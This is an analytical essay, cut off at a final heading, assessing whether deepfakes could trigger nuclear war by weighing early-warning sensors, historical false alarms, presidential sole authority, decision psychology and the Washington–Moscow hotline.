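# The sceptical case on deepfakes and nuclear war: sensors, procedures and hotlines

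## The feared scenario and the path from a warning to a launch order

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Some nuclear policy analysts fear that a convincing one could lead a government to use nuclear weapons. In the simplest version, a president sees a forged recording of an enemy leader announcing an attack, believes it, and orders a strike in reply. Sceptics think this very unlikely because a video on social media would not change how governments handle a suspected attack. Governments learn of attacks from classified sensors, they say, and decide how to respond through rehearsed procedures. Some can also ask the other side what is happening over a hotline, a dedicated, secure channel for use in a crisis.

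People in this dispute tend to conflate whether a fake could trigger a launch by itself with whether it could help start or worsen a conflict that later turns nuclear through the usual process of mobilisation, clashes and fear. A person can answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

### The scenario at its strongest

The worry is that deepfakes could mislead the officials who check a warning of attack, as well as the president. Erin Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) describes how US officials make that check. When the early warning system (the satellites, radars and command centres that detect and report missile launches) picks up a threat, officials look for confirmation in both secret and unclassified sources, which might include satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign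 news. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then choose what to pass upward and how to present it. Dumbacher points out that the president who receives this information looks at deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them. The president may have only minutes to judge whether an attack has begun, needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and cannot recall a missile once it has left.

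In some of Dumbacher's examples, the sensors correctly detect a real event, but a deepfake leads a leader to misinterpret it. The leader mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on US allies. A sceptic can reply that radar shows where a missile is heading, and a test missile would not be heading for Washington. This reply is weaker for exercises close to an ally, because a rehearsal and an attack can look alike until late.

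Dumbacher also worries that AI software inside the warning system could report an attack nobody has launched. This would be a model's error rather than a forgery, and it is one reason Dumbacher wants AI kept out of early warning.

Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University, is less concerned with any single fake than with the volume of text, images and video that AI models can now produce, and with how little skill this takes. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026, Lin argues that analysts have to treat every plausible false lead as potentially meaningful, which uses up their capacity, shortens the time left for decisions and pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgement. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026) reprinted the passages that describe this mechanism.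 Lin also writes that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". That claim is hard to check because governments keep their crisis briefings secret.

Lin works through three hypothetical cases, which a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists as Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening piece of the same magazine issue, explains that AI in these cases shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals nuclear-armed states use to show one another their intentions. All three cases are set where armed forces already watch each other closely, so they are more relevant to whether AI could worsen a conflict than to whether it could cause a launch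 out of the blue. In the later *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue more bluntly that current AI systems could trigger nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information.

The worry predates today's generative AI tools. *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a 2020 Hoover Institution volume edited by Lin, Harold Trinkunas and Benjamin Loehrke, examined how the global information ecosystem affects the risk of nuclear conflict. Its contributors wrote mostly about social media, rumour and the psychology of leaders and publics. Generative AI adds volume and realism to the problem they described.

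### From detection to launch

How much a fake could do depends on what stands between an alarm and a launch. The American path is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the systems that support it, which number 250 by some estimates and operate on the ground, in the air and in space.

Detection starts in orbit, where infrared satellites watch for missile launches worldwide. Ground radars then detect and track the missiles as they approach. A single assessment system combines data from the satellites, the radars and sensors that detect nuclear explosions to establish whether North America or US assets or allies are under attack. The system relies on dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensor types working on different physical principles should confirm an attack. Software does part of the detecting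 and tracking, but human operators still interpret the result, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. They need to understand the political and military situation to tell whether a launch is a genuine threat. Some of that context comes from open-source information, meaning anything publicly available, a vulnerability that worries Dumbacher.

If the system identifies an attack, or an event that nobody can explain, the president joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. The network that carried the warning then carries advice on response options to the president, and the president's choice to the forces. A military aide who stays near the president holds the "football", a briefcase that cannot launch anything itself. According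 to PolicyRisk, it lets the president send an authenticated order through Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, to the launch crews. An authenticated order is one proven to come from the sender it names and to be unaltered.

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but some missiles might arrive in half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). If the United States wants to fire before the incoming warheads damage its weapons or its command system, then identifying, assessing, communicating, deciding and launching must all fit inside the flight time. The service's *Defense Primer* (2020) reports analysts' estimate that, after allowing for the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. That leaves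 about twenty minutes for everybody else if the flight lasts half an hour, and every step has to be shorter if it lasts fifteen minutes.

Newer weapons may shorten the schedule further. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and says that a hypersonic weapon reduces it to less than ten. These weapons are boost-glide vehicles such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27. Defenders detect them later because they manoeuvre around sensors and defences, not because they fly much faster than an ordinary long-range missile. Singer's lower figure probably overstates the loss for a country with infrared satellites, because a rocket still has to lift the glider and the satellites are designed to detect rocket launches. Gliders mostly reduce the time left after radar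 has confirmed what the satellites detected.

The haste comes from launch on warning, the option to fire one's own missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Dumbacher writes that both US and Russian forces stand ready to do this. The option exists because missiles in silos, and the command system itself, might not survive an attack. But current US policy also lets the president wait until after an enemy weapon has struck, rather than decide within ten minutes. The United States could still retaliate at that point, so Dumbacher argues that accuracy should take precedence over speed.

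Sole authority, the president's power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent, dates from August 1945. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, US forces planned to drop a third bomb on August 19. When President Truman learned of the plan, he told military leaders not to use another atomic weapon without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons 2025, *A Sobering Duty*). Today the president may ask for advice before ordering a first strike or retaliation, but does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress. The advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. At his 2016 confirmation hearing to lead Strategic Command, General John Hyten said that his job was to give advice and that the president had the authority to order a launch.

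The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch is a problem for the sceptics. Much of the procedure exists to prevent unauthorised launches, and it does little to stop a president who has been deceived from ordering a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, people who want to limit this authority mostly accept that there would be no time to consult Congress with missiles in the air. They argue that a president could take the time in other circumstances.

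Much less is public about other nuclear states. Singer writes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. Outsiders mostly have to guess how a warning would reach the chairman and who would be on the call. North Korea, which appears in one of Lin's three cases, has no publicly known missile-warning satellites. The argument from layers of independent sensors therefore applies mainly to the United States and Russia, and it is weaker for states with fewer sensors.

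### Where a fake could enter

A deepfake could enter this path at three points, and the safeguards at those points differ so much that a general verdict on deepfakes is of little use.

**Imitating an attack.** In this scenario, false material reaches the people or software that assess warnings. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations at American University, told Coda Story that an intruder might hack a system to insert unreliable data rather than to stop it working. James Johnson, author of the book *AI and the Bomb*, says that where software interprets military imagery, realistic synthetic data could make it hard to determine when an attack is taking place. This category also includes a model that reports a non-existent attack through its own error, and a forged video of a mushroom cloud, although a video on the internet does not affect the satellites or radars. To make the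 warning crews themselves see an attack, someone would have to corrupt more than one kind of sensor at the same time and make the false readings agree.

A forger could try to deceive either a launch crew or an opposing government. Sending a crew a fake order in the cloned voice of its own president seems very unlikely to work, because crews act on authenticated messages and even a perfect imitation of a voice does not contain the codes. But no code protects an opposing government from a forged speech in which an enemy leader declares war. Forgers have already imitated national leaders in this way. In 2022 a fake Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and in 2023 a fake Vladimir Putin announced full mobilisation.

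False information can change a government's beliefs about an adversary's intentions days or months before any alarm. Satellites can detect a launch or bombers on a runway, but people have to judge what the other government means to do next from scraps of information, many of them public. The most troubling recent case came in the spring of 2026, when a US Special Operations Command analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Nobody forged anything, and the episode was a long way from a launch order, but an AI-made falsehood did get into official channels, which is the part sceptics tend to find difficult.

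### The sceptical answer and who gives it

In its strongest form, the sceptical case is that a fake could cause a launch on its own only if several things went wrong together. The fake would have to reach and convince someone involved in the launch decision, and that person would have to keep believing it while the duty crews reported that no missiles were in the air. The president would then have to order a nuclear strike because of the fake, despite that report, before anyone exposed the forgery or telephoned the other capital.

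It seems to me that the sceptics' best argument is that a forged speech or explosion does not start the ten-minute deadline. That deadline exists because warheads are on their way, so it begins when sensors detect a launch. If the satellites and radars show nothing, a president loses very little by waiting an hour, which gives several intelligence agencies a good chance of exposing a deepfake. The president would face both a convincing fake and the need for haste only if the fake coincided with a real launch or a false alarm in the warning system.

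Critics of the sceptical case reply that a forger can create such a coincidence by waiting for a missile test or an exercise before releasing the video. Some feared attacks would also not show up on missile sensors even if they were real. Dumbacher mentions a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and no early warning satellite could confirm or refute a report of one. And because sole authority extends to a first strike, a president persuaded by fakes that an attack was coming could order one without an alarm. These are real gaps in the sceptical case, but only the well-timed fake brings back the ten-minute deadline. The other two leave hours or days for advisers to object and evidence to come in, so they fit better with a slide into war than with a sudden launch.

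Few writers argue the sceptical case directly. One has to piece it together from work on related questions by people who, at best, partly agree with it.

Readers are most likely to mistake Peter W. Singer's June 2026 essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers for a statement of the sceptical case on deepfakes. Singer does argue that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon, but the argument is about delegation. Singer thinks governments would not let a machine decide on a launch or follow its advice blindly. In Singer's view, AI systems are too easy for an opponent to manipulate, and there are no data from nuclear wars to train them on. US law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch. Above all, Singer argues, political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give away the biggest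 decision of their lives.

None of this protects against a deepfake, which deceives the human in the loop, as Singer acknowledges. The same essay warns that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times. On miscalculation, it says that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated imagery and spread it online. Singer therefore supports the sceptics on autonomous launch but shares their critics' concern that leaders could be deceived.

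In 2025 RAND, the US research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The team judged nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction, as ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports. That finding supports the sceptical case less than it seems to, because it concerns whether a nuclear war would kill everyone and leaves open how easily a falsehood could start one. The study also lists deception and disinformation among three ways in which AI might bring about nuclear use, according to a summary in The Sociable.

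Two other lines of work are closer to the sceptical case. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, treats institutions rather than digital detection tools as the backstop against deepfakes, though the paper is about knowledge in general and not nuclear use. The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka has argued more broadly that disinformation seldom changes how states act towards each other.

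The nuclear version rests on the premise that commanders rely on secret channels and ignore other sources. This premise appears most plainly in *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020), a workshop report from the Institute for Security and Technology. The report accepts that nuclear commanders' insulation from unclassified data may once have limited the influence of false information, but questions whether that insulation still holds.

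## Whether independent sensors would expose a false attack

The sceptics' case depends mostly on the satellites and radars of the early warning system, which has raised several serious false alarms of its own.

### What each sensor measures

Infrared satellites can detect a missile launch soon after ignition because the rocket's exhaust is hot enough to stand out from orbit. Operators can then compare the heat pattern with those of earlier missiles. The engine burns out within minutes, and the warheads coast through space, too cool for launch-detection satellites to follow.

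Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes from a solid object to find its position and speed, from which a computer can project where it will land. But the curve of the Earth hides a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describe the likely order of detection in a Soviet attack. Satellites would detect the launches first, coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later.

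This is dual phenomenology, and it is useful because the two sensors have different weaknesses. In 1960 a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The moon does not look like a rocket engine to an infrared sensor. Sunlit clouds sometimes look like one, but they do not follow a missile's path on radar. Two identical sensors would not offer this protection, because whatever fooled one would probably fool the other.

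A video adds no heat above a missile field and reflects no radar pulse, so it changes neither the heat reading nor the radar reading. To falsify either one, a forger would have to tamper with the data on its way from the sensors to the command posts, which requires access that nobody needs to fake a speech. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions provide another check against a forged mushroom cloud. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how officers must assess each detonation they report.

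### When a fake and an alarm coincide

A fake could still change how officials interpret an alarm. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose officials put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000,000 on an ordinary day, and a convincing fake raises this to 1 in 1,000. A satellite alarm then sounds, which is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than without one. The radar, which would miss only 1 attack in 1,000, detects nothing.

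| Believed chance of attack | Without the fake | With the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After the satellite alarm | about 0.1% | about 50% |
| After the radar detects nothing | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |

With the fake, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies them by 1,000, which makes them about even. The empty radar screen then divides them by roughly 1,000, leaving officials about as worried as they were after the fake and before the alarm.

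Radar cannot help expose a false attack if a president has to decide before the radar could have detected a real one. According to the National Security Archive, the infrared satellites that the United States was preparing to deploy at the end of the 1960s would give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, and the northern radars about 15. For an intercontinental missile, the gap is therefore 10 to 15 minutes, up to half the flight.

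William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) about a conference call at four in the morning on October 3. One of three west coast radars had indicated, "with high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

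A factor of 1,000 is a high estimate of how much a forgery could raise the believed chance of attack. A real crisis, with troops moving and leaders making threats, could raise it as much without one.

The example also assumes that the sensors fail independently. If each gives a false alarm on 1 occasion in 1,000, two unrelated false alarms would coincide on 1 occasion in 1,000,000. But if one in ten of the satellite's false alarms came from a fault that also produced a false radar report, the two would coincide on about 1 occasion in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The obvious place for a shared fault is the computer centre that combines the data, where the two best-documented American alarms began.

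### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), operators saw the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

In a memo to President Carter attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers had exposed the error. Other command posts received some data straight from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, and within a minute officers there noticed that the two did not match. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars, also working, had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Brown wrote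 that officers judged the threat false in under six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert level. Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown was writing within two weeks of the alarm and had access to the records, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

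This alarm is good evidence for the sceptics. The test data simulated a realistic attack on the official displays, a stronger deception than a forger could expect to achieve with a video, yet the raw sensor data exposed it within minutes. The circumstances may have helped, however. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials might have been more nervous if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. Investigators also did not fully explain the fault. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the precise failure.

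The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews started their engines anyway.

Hart and Goldwater traced the error to a chip in a communications device. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. Officers grew suspicious because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible sequence, and different command posts saw different attacks. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days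 later, engineers trying to reproduce the fault set off the same alarm, and crews started their engines again.

In the best-known story from these months, Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely, because the hour of that alarm fits the story and a faulty chip was turning zeros into twos, which could explain the figure of 2,200. On either date, the other sensors showed that the alarm was false, but only just before the president would have heard of it.

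Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, relies on their findings to call claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated", and stresses that nobody has ever convened the highest level of warning conference, which brings in the president. The GAO, the congressional auditor, told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be right, because the crews were far from launching weapons but had started their engines before anyone compared the two sets of data. They did so because standing instructions told the duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. The Air Force then changed the instructions so that, in most conditions, the officer compares the data first.

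### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

In September 1983, weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet early warning system indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), he reasoned that the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and that the system was new and relatively untested. Sunlight passing through clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

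A sceptic can say that a trained human caught a machine's mistake, as the designers of such systems intend, and that a report from Petrov would still have had to go through other people before anyone launched. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done with a satellite report and empty radar screens, so Dumbacher goes further than the evidence in writing that, without Petrov's decision, they would have had reason to fire.

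The case still gives dual phenomenology little support, because neither of Petrov's reasons came from radar. He relied on a belief about how Americans would fight and on distrust of his own equipment. Forged material might change such a belief. An officer who had just seen a convincing video of a US president announcing a limited strike could have found an attack with five missiles plausible. A more reliable satellite system would have weakened the distrust.

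In January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket rising from Norway, a Black Brant XII carrying scientific instruments. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on, before the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia.

Petrov's reasoning would not have helped here, because a lone missile could have been the start of an attack. Diagrams by the physicist Theodore Postol (2022) show how a single nuclear explosion at high altitude would ionise the air above Russia's radars and blind them. Sceptics argue that a few minutes of tracking resolved the doubt and nobody fired. Their critics answer that the alarm over a peacetime research flight reached President Yeltsin. How seriously his advisers took it remains in dispute. A second type of sensor could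 only have confirmed that a rocket was in the air, which would not have told the crews its purpose.

### How much four survivals prove

None of these alarms involved a forgery, so they show how the checks cope with accidents, not with an attacker who can adapt to them. The faulty chip in 1980 was detected because it produced nonsensical numbers, whereas a person feeding false data into the system would try to make the numbers agree. But that person would first have to get into the system, while the test data behind the 1979 alarm were already in it.

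Four alarms that ended without a launch also set only a weak limit on the risk. If each had carried a one in four chance of a launch, there would still have been a 32% chance that none occurred. By the usual 95% standard, they rule out only risks above about 53% per alarm. Including lesser alarms would lower that limit to about 2%, if all 147 of the conferences on possible threats to North America that Hart and Goldwater counted between January 1979 and June 1980 are treated as safe outcomes. But most of those alarms were easy to dismiss, so they reveal little about a rare alarm that looks real.

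### Open sources and missing sensors

Dumbacher's most direct challenge to the sceptics is that officials verifying an attack also look at news and social media. This weakens the claim that warning is isolated from public falsehoods. In the worked example, though, such material belongs in the first row, because it can make an attack seem likelier beforehand but cannot supply a missing radar track.

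A deepfake has more influence when the launch is real but its target is unclear. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Two kinds of sensor can agree about such a launch and still leave its target unclear. Until the projected area shrinks, officials have to rely on what they think Moscow intends, and a fake could affect that judgement. Dumbacher wants people on emergency calls to consider only verified and unaltered data, but they might then also have to ignore a true but unverified report, such as early news of an exercise.

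The sceptics' argument is weaker still for states with no known launch-detection satellites, such as North Korea. A country that depends on radar alone gets its warning later and has no second kind of sensor to check it against. It has no satellites to raise a false alarm and little basis for launching on warning, but it also can't disprove a rumoured launch by checking that satellites have detected nothing. If its leaders fear losing a small arsenal, they may be tempted to fire first. For these states, the main danger from a fake is probably a mistaken belief about an enemy's plans, which missile sensors do little to correct.

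American standards for missile warning also vary. Hayes finds that Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, which may since have been replaced, requires unambiguous warning of an attack on North America but lets regional commands accept more false reports so that warnings arrive faster. Regional missiles arrive too soon for a stricter standard. The regional and strategic warning networks are separate but share satellites and ground stations, so Hayes worries that a regional error could spread to the strategic network.

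### AI inside the warning system

US policy keeps the decision to launch with a human, but the Pentagon has been moving towards using more AI in the systems that inform that decision. In July 2025 it asked Congress for money to add new technologies to nuclear command and control, Dumbacher reports. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited bids for software to identify space and missile threats. The software should combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). In its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the unit asks for alerts with confidence scores that could go to a human analyst or feed automated workflows. Peck presents this as a missile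 defence project, and it is not a plan to automate nuclear warning.

There are good reasons to want such tools. Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift at the main US satellite warning base, whereas combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. AI might also spot a failing sensor, although failing sensors did not cause the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Messmer adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time.

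The main technical objection is the shortage of data. Dumbacher points out that nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a model on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic examples. The model might then perform worst in the rare case that matters most, a real attack. Keeping a human in the loop would only partly solve this. Messmer notes that US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators involved.

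For deepfakes, the bigger worry is that combining the data could undo the sensors' independence. If one model takes in radar tracks, satellite data and intelligence reports and produces a single score, a false report could raise the score even though no sensor had detected anything. The analyst's report about the Chinese ship shows that AI-made falsehoods can get into official files. The notice does call for transparent reasoning and a record of where data came from, which would help an officer with time to look. Officers in 1979 and 1980 had a simpler safeguard because they could compare the processed warning with data straight from the sensors. A new system would need to keep showing duty crews those direct feeds, and the crews would need to keep checking them routinely.

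## Whether leaders would pause and reach each other in time

If duty crews cannot tell whether an attack is real, the decision passes to a president and a few advisers on a conference call. Sceptics expect them to slow down and, if still unsure, to ask the other side what is happening. Critics doubt that a frightened leader with minutes left would do either.

### The case for waiting

A conference call lets officers who have seen the sensor data contradict a president who has seen a video. Authentication stops an impostor from ordering a launch. But the sceptics' best point is that the president does not have to fire. Submarines carry more than half of the long-range warheads the United States has deployed, and an attacker has no reliable way to find them at sea. A president who waits might lose the missiles in silos but could still retaliate.

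A rough calculation shows how sure a president would need to be before firing early. Let p be the chance that the attack is real. Firing at once makes sense only if p times the harm of waiting during a real attack exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of firing at a false alarm. If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 100 times worse than losing the silo missiles by waiting, p has to exceed 100/101, or about 99%. In the earlier worked example, a convincing fake and a satellite alarm together left officials only about 50% sure that the attack was real.

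The ratio of 100 is illustrative, and the calculation omits the fear that a strike on Washington would leave nobody able to order retaliation. The United States keeps airborne command posts and a line of succession for that case, though a president might not want to rely on them.

Critics reply that sole authority leaves a president free to ignore this reasoning. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but a president who sincerely believed an attack was under way would claim self-defence, and an officer could hardly judge that claim in a few minutes.

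### Psychic numbing

The psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin doubt that people can make the decision well even with good information. They set out an early version of the argument in a workshop paper, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2018), and their October 2026 article adds AI to it. Their main concept is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. They also argue that an immediate goal, such as stopping an attack or saving troops, can draw attention away from consequences that are far larger but harder to picture, such as ruined harvests.

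Their evidence comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes in full. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose to end it sooner, with no further American troop deaths, by destroying a city with a nuclear weapon. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% supported it. In the group that read it would kill 2 million, support was 27.6%, only four percentage points lower for twenty times as many deaths.

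The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, so about 35% chose the smaller one, which would kill 100,000 people. The larger strike had made the smaller one look moderate, which worries Slovic and Lin because the Pentagon has been reviewing ways to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis.

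Numbing would shrink the ratio in the calculation above. A president who felt that starting a nuclear war by mistake was no worse than losing the silo missiles would need to be only 50% sure of an attack to launch, and the fake and the alarm left officials about that sure.

The experiment is weaker evidence about deepfakes than about nuclear weapons. The participants were members of the public choosing a first strike in a conventional war, with no deadline and no uncertain warning to interpret. They also had accurate casualty figures. Slovic and Lin emphasise this because it means more accurate information would not solve the problem, but it also means a leader can choose badly without being deceived by a deepfake.

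Slovic and Lin illustrate how AI could add to the pressure by imagining a system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during an exercise, and a worried official who takes the movement for possible preparations for an attack. Leaders with few advisers willing to disagree may be the most exposed. Rose McDermott, in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that authoritarian rulers of newer nuclear states are freer to act on their biases, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity (unwarranted trust in one's own reading of the evidence).

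One remedy would be to make waiting the policy rather than just an option. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that the nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Leaders who had never rehearsed making a decision in ten minutes would presumably feel less pressure to decide that quickly.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

A leader who does pause can check with the other side. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first long settlement offer. A tougher demand from Moscow arrived before they had finished their reply. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, which opened on August 30.

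The Washington-Moscow hotline began as a teleprinter link, though popular culture depicts it as a red telephone. Officials chose text because a leader speaking live might be misheard or mistranslated, or might answer in anger. Text gives both sides a record and some time to think. Each side writes in its own language, and the receiving side translates.

The hotline's original encryption used two identical tapes of random characters, one at each end. The sender's machine combined each character of the message with the next character on the tape, the receiver's machine reversed the step, and the operators never used that stretch of tape again. Anyone who tapped the cable would get gibberish, and so would the receiver if an outsider sent a message enciphered with a different tape. Each government delivered the tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other capital, and neither had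 to reveal its more secret cipher machines.

Operators test the line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Russians on odd ones. They have traditionally sent passages of literature, because a test that looked like a political message could cause the confusion the line is meant to prevent. The two governments added satellite links in 1978 and fax machines in 1986, which let them send maps. Under a 2008 agreement, they moved to a computer link with email and chat.

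A cloned voice would not work on this system, because operators at a fixed terminal expect enciphered text. A forger would have to take over a terminal or steal the keys, and a convincing imitation would help with neither. This is probably the sceptics' strongest claim, but it covers only one line. Leaders and ministers mostly talk by telephone, video call and messaging app. In November 2022, on the night a missile killed two people in Poland, a Russian hoaxer posing as Emmanuel Macron got through to President Andrzej Duda. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers.

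*Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists as a deepfake an earlier call to Duda from a man posing as the UN secretary-general, but the callers appear to have relied on an ordinary impression, without AI.

### The hoax call of November 2008

The most dangerous known hoax call also didn't need AI. On November 28, 2008, during the Mumbai attacks, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. According to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, which broke the story, the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against those responsible. Zardari's staff had put the call through without the usual checks. Pakistan reportedly placed its air force on high alert, and for about a day other governments feared a war.

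Pakistani officials told their allies that India had threatened them. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, recalled in her memoirs that she tried to reach Mukherjee and at first got no answer. When he called back, he asked her whether he would be away in his constituency if India were about to start a war. Mukherjee later said publicly that he had made no such call to Zardari.

Some details remain in dispute. Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call had come from an Indian foreign ministry number, though callers can fake the number a phone displays. In her memoirs, Rice attributes the scare to stern words that Mukherjee had spoken to Pakistan's foreign minister, not to a hoax. In 2009 *Dawn* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan for the murder of the journalist Daniel Pearl, and reported that Sheikh had used a smuggled mobile phone.

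Both sides of the dispute can use this case. A prisoner with a phone seems to have reached the president of a nuclear state and caused a military alert, and voice cloning would make such a hoax easier. But the alert involved conventional aircraft, and calls between people who knew each other exposed the mistake within about a day. Those calls worked because there was time for them. Rice's first attempts to reach Mukherjee failed, which would have mattered far more if missiles had been in the air. The case is much better evidence that a hoax could contribute to a gradual escalation into war than that it could trigger a sudden launch.

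### The "dirty bomb" calls of October 2022

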